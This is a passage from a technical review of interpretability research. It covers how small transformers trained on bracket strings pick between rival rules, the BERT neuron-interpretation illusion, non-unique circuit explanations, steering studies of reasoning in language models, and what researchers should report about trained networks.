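Starting parameters can also affect which rule a network learns when the training data fits two rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every invalid string failed both conditions. A network could therefore classify the strings correctly by either counting brackets or checking their nesting. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing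 brackets but is not properly nested.

All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training. On strings that separated the rules, most networks formed two clusters, one for counting and one for nesting. Networks in a third, small cluster classified these strings by their first bracket alone, although this rule would have failed on half the invalid strings in training. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three could learn either rule, depending on their settings and random seed. Weight decay favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two.

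These results support designed data as much as they count against it, because adding strings such as "())(" to the training set would penalize counting directly. Without those strings, the number of layers, weight decay and chance determined which rule the network learned, and the effect of weight decay reversed between two layers and three. A researcher cannot assume that weight decay will select the intended rule in one architecture because it did so in another.

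### Explanations that fit only some inputs

An explanation of a network can depend on the inputs used to find it, just as a learned rule can depend on the training set. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with BERT, an early language model. They passed 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model and read the ten from each source that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one Wikipedia dataset described events and began with dates, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking out or handling objects.

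Two annotators looked for patterns in such sets of ten, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which combine many neurons in arbitrary proportions. A clear pattern was therefore not evidence that a neuron had a special role.

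Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the data. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of the model's internal space, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore resemble one another within a dataset but differ between datasets. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some analyses may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that each promote a particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently, and takes its examples from a varied collection of texts. It concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activation in only one kind of text.

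The reachability shortcut in Section 6 is a similar case, but that circuit was small enough for researchers to read the rule from its weights. In a larger network, they usually have to infer what a part does from its behaviour on a sample of inputs.

Removing the part does not always answer the question either. Using only strings like those in training, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Networks with at least one such head usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. A similar pattern predicted which rule 79 other transformers used to turn English statements into questions.

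The researchers then forced every head in the bracket networks to attend equally to all earlier positions. This made networks with one type of head worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, but it made networks with another, much more common type better at it. In those networks, the attention pattern had correctly predicted use of the nesting rule while interfering with it. The change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A test of necessity that uses only inputs like the training data can therefore miss a part that matters on other inputs.

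He and colleagues partly avoided this problem by removing connections on the unfamiliar test graphs rather than on the training paths. Such predictions are harder to make for a single network whose possible rules are unknown. Li and colleagues had hundreds of trained networks and knew in advance which rules to look for, and they acknowledge that both conditions may fail for real models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

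### Whether an explanation is unique

Even on a fixed set of inputs, more than one explanation may pass the usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines two ways of explaining a network. One finds a circuit first and then interprets it. The other starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for internal values that match its steps. The paper's experiments found several valid answers with both methods:

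- different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour;
- one circuit can have several interpretations;
- several algorithms can match the same network;
- one algorithm can match different parts of the network.

A network can have more than one sufficient circuit. Suppose that it classifies a node as reachable if either of two units is positive, and that both are positive for exactly the reachable nodes. Each unit is sufficient because it reproduces every answer alone, but neither is necessary because removing just one changes no answers.

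A sparsity penalty discourages such duplicates, and a network with only the ten parameters that two Bellman–Ford steps require cannot hold a second circuit. The same network can still be described in more than one way. If the first layer doubles every distance, as in the example in Section 3, a researcher could call the intermediate values distances in different units or treat the doubling as a separate step. The final output can also be described, without mentioning steps, as the length of the shortest route with at most two edges. The intermediate values favour the Bellman–Ford description, because after one layer they are the one-step distances up to a constant factor.

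Researchers agree less about how to choose between explanations of larger networks. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the field has no accepted measures of whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful. A circuit found in a network without a strong penalty may therefore be one of several that explain the same behavior. A simple way to check is to run the search again with a different scoring method or a different corruption.

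### From small networks to language models

Most of the small-network studies in this section do not claim that their circuits appear in language models. Zhong and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues both list their restriction to modular addition as a limitation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do point out that if small networks learned unrelated circuits for one task, a language model might contain many such circuits, and finding one would reveal little about the others.

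Research on language models uses different evidence. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) studied how models solve four kinds of problem: planning a short tour of several cities, satisfying a set of logical conditions, competition mathematics and finding routes in graphs. They worked mainly with Phi-4 and a version of it further trained in reasoning, and also ran checks on Llama and Qwen models.

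They collected the models' written reasoning on more than 100 examples per task, along with the internal values at each token. An algorithm sorted these values into 50 clusters. Another language model then labelled each cluster by the operation it seemed to represent, such as "choosing the nearest city", based on a sample of 50 tokens and the words around them. To test a label, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over the tokens in that cluster and added the result to the model's internal values. If the label was right, the model's text should show more of that operation.

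They report that this worked, that they could transfer some operations between tasks, and that adding or subtracting these averages combined their effects. They conclude that reasoning in language models can be understood as movement through a set of basic algorithmic operations.

These experiments show that a direction inside the model can cause a recognizable kind of step, but not that the model normally depends on that direction or that the operation is correct on all inputs. A direction that produced more mentions of nearby cities could pass a text-based test even if the model chose its route some other way. The labels also come from particular tasks, so the lesson of the BERT study applies. Testing the directions on other tasks, as Lippl and colleagues did, is a good safeguard.

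Researchers cannot use a designed set to answer the same questions about a language model, because the model's training data already exists and nobody chose it to distinguish between rival rules. They can still list the rival rules and construct test inputs for which those rules give different answers. For route finding, these could include graphs in which the nearest next city lies on a longer route. Such tests can rule out particular shortcuts, but they do not show how the model finds the correct answer.

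### Known answers and worst-case proofs

Networks trained on designed sets are artificial, but they are relevant to other work because researchers can use them to test methods for finding circuits. In most networks, nobody knows the correct circuit, so researchers can judge such a method only by indirect scores. For two steps of Bellman–Ford, the theory gives the circuit's correct size and structure in advance. When one of the four scoring methods in Section 6 returned 12 connections instead of ten, He and colleagues could therefore see that two were unnecessary.

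A researcher can also set the weights by hand so that the first layer triples every edge weight. The network then has a known error, which a good method should reveal. Random data provides no such known error unless the researcher first works out what the network learned.

Success on a known case does not show which method will work best elsewhere. The method that returned 12 connections instead of the exact circuit often had the best scores on the seven-task network. Ranking by weight size found the exact circuit in the designed network but usually had the worst scores on the seven tasks. The designed case is therefore better for exposing errors in a method than for ranking methods.

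The other defence is a theorem by Wittig and colleagues that limits the error on every allowed input, including graphs of any size, given a suitable training set and penalty. They point out that earlier analyses mostly limited the average error on inputs from the training distribution, which allows complete failure on rare inputs, such as the full-length carries in Section 2. They present textbook algorithms as a controlled setting for studying what networks can learn, and do not propose replacing ordinary shortest-path programs with neural networks.

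The proofs apply only to networks that meet their conditions. One condition is that the loss is close enough to its minimum, and training may not get it that low. But a precise claim about a small class of networks is easier to check than a general claim about all networks, and it shows which condition to relax next.

### What to report

Readers need to know what the researchers held fixed to judge how far a result extends. The table lists what a report should state, using the two-task network of He and colleagues from Section 6 as an example.

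| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Two layers with min aggregation and self-links, 64 units in each hidden layer, and eight numbers per node between layers |
| Penalty | L1 with a coefficient of 0.001, plus weight decay of 0.01 |
| Seeds | Five runs, all with the same function in different neurons |
| Rivals excluded | Counting edges instead of adding their weights; tripling the weights in one layer |
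| Rivals not excluded | Deciding reachability from the computed distance, which the network learned to do |
| Range of inputs tested | 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes, with β always 1,000 and no reachable node far enough away to cross the learned threshold |
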